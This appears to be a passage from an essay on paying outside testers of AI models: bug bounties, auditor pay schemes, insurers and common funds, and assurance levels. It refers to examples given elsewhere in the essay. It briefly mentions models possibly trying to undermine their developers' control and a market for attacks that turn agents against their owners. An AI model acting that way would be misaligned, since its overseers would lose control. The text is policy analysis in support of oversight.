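For ordinary software, bug hunters can often earn more by selling a flaw than by reporting it. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Apple raised its top award to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that could take the total above $5 million. The advertised prices are for complete and reliable attacks, which few people can produce, so they overstate what a typical flaw would sell for.

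It is unclear whether safety flaws in AI models have buyers at close to these prices. A jailbreak may stop working as soon as the company updates its filters, which lowers its value to a buyer. A method for stealing a model, or for turning its agents against their owner, could be worth far more. If a company had to match the sale price of such a finding, it would need to offer bounties much larger than $25,000.

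Bounty programs can also attract too many invalid reports, now that AI makes reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, estimated in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports described real vulnerabilities and that about 20% looked like AI-generated rubbish. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

A bounty can withstand people submitting guesses only if claims are cheap to check. Suppose the bounty is 10 and writing a report with an AI tool costs 0.01. Sending a report is then profitable on average whenever its chance of being right is above one in a thousand. If the company spends 0.5 checking each report, reports near that threshold cost it about 500 to check for every real flaw they reveal.

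A small deposit, refunded for any serious report, would stop most bad reports, but many hunters would refuse to pay one and limited liability rules it out. Companies can instead limit the programme to invited hunters or require a working demonstration that software can check. AI tools also make real testing cheaper, which lowers the bounty needed to get it done. A programme that can filter out bad reports could therefore get more findings for its money.

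### Paying auditors unless they miss something

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that a government should not pay auditors for each safety violation they catch. They study a proposed market in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies hire private regulators, who act as auditors, to show that the companies meet those targets. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour has been earning more.

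Companies adapt to how closely they are watched, which is a problem for paying auditors per catch. Suppose, for example, that a company behaves safely when its auditor is vigilant and recklessly when the auditor is lax. Vigilance costs the auditor 1, and the government's reward is 4.

| Auditor | Net earnings if paid only for a catch | Net earnings if paid unless it misses something |
|---|---|---|
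| Vigilant | −1 | 3 |
| Lax | 0 | 0 |

If auditors are paid only when they catch unsafe behaviour, a vigilant auditor loses money when its vigilance makes the company behave safely, because it then has nothing to catch. Auditors therefore stop being vigilant, and companies become reckless again. Bova and his co-authors propose always paying the auditor unless it turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour that it should have detected, so that it earns as much for deterring such behaviour as for detecting it.

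The scheme works only if enough misses are discovered. If a miss is discovered with probability d, a lax auditor keeps the 4 with probability 1 − d, and vigilance is the better choice only if 4d is at least 1. At least a quarter of all misses must therefore be discovered. The scheme also doesn't reward vigilance towards a company that would behave safely anyway, because even a lax auditor then has nothing to miss.

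Someone must also decide which flaws an auditor should have detected. In the three-test example, an honest auditor misses an existing flaw one time in eight. If the government excused such misses, an auditor that had faked its tests would ask for the same excuse, so the government would have to inspect the auditor's records. If it excused none, it would withhold pay from some honest auditors, and honest auditors would want more money to make up for that risk.

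In that example, the rule would pay the same sum for every report that proves right. A payment of 10 is just enough to get the tester to run all three tests. The expected bill is 10 × 15/16, or about 9.4, compared with 7.375 for the contract that pays 10 and 6. The single payment is simpler, but it pays more than necessary for clean reports.

### Letting insurers or a common fund pay

Another proposal is for an insurer to choose and pay the auditor. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen suggested this for company accounts in 2002, with each company buying insurance against losses from errors in its accounts. An AI developer could likewise buy insurance against harm from its models. The insurer would then lose money if a false clean report led to harm, whereas the developer mainly wants to release its product.

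The insurer values a catch only up to the losses it covers. Suppose the flaw in the running example causes damage of 16 if nobody catches it, and findings can be proved. An insurer that covers all of the damage does best with a bounty of 6, which buys two tests. If the policy covers only half of the damage, the best bounty is 4, which buys one test. For the largest AI risks, where the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay, the gap between damage and coverage might be enormous. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate how likely such events are, and they could exclude them from the policy.

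A common fund avoids the policy limit. Companies or taxpayers would pay into it, and someone other than the developer would choose the auditor. The experiment in Gujarat combined such a fund with random assignment, rechecks and pay for accuracy. A fund alone would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor directly, but it would not show whether the auditor had done any work. It would also matter a great deal who controlled the fund. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organizations.

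### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, focuses more on what an audit must include than on a payment formula. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a particular system at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, which would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It also sets conditions for independence so that the company under audit cannot shape the conclusions.

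The levels would tell readers how far to trust a clean report. The six-week and four-month pilots at OpenAI look closest to the bottom of the scale, since the company agrees the scope in advance and controls access. Assigning a level would not make an auditor work hard, and developers might object to the cost and to the risk of leaks at the upper levels. Continuous verification has no last test, so the sponsor cannot hold all the pay until the end. An auditor that must stay for years needs regular pay, and it keeps what it has already received if it leaves.

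### What the contracts would need

It is hard to pay testers for accurate findings mainly because the truth about AI risks is often unavailable. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. A transcript could prove that a model did, but no comparable evidence could prove that none ever has, so nobody could safely promise to pay for a report that correctly finds no such attempts.

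| Arrangement | How the truth comes out | Who can end the search early | What the auditor could earn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded testing for a flat fee or no fee | Proven findings only | The developer, by limiting time and access; the tester, by leaving | Jobs or contracts at AI companies |
| Bug bounty | The hunter demonstrates the flaw | Each hunter at any time; the company, by closing the programme | Sale of the flaw to a broker |
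| Pay unless the auditor misses something | A later incident or a government check | The auditor; the company, by changing auditors | Fees from companies that want leniency |
| Insurer chooses and pays | A claim for damage | The insurer, by cancelling the work; the developer, by changing insurers | Work for the developers it audits |

Delayed publication can make findings even harder to verify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix flaws before findings are published. This protects users from attackers, but the flaw may be gone by the time the finding is public, and outsiders could then no longer check it. If an auditor's pay depended on such a finding, someone would need to record the evidence before the flaw was fixed.
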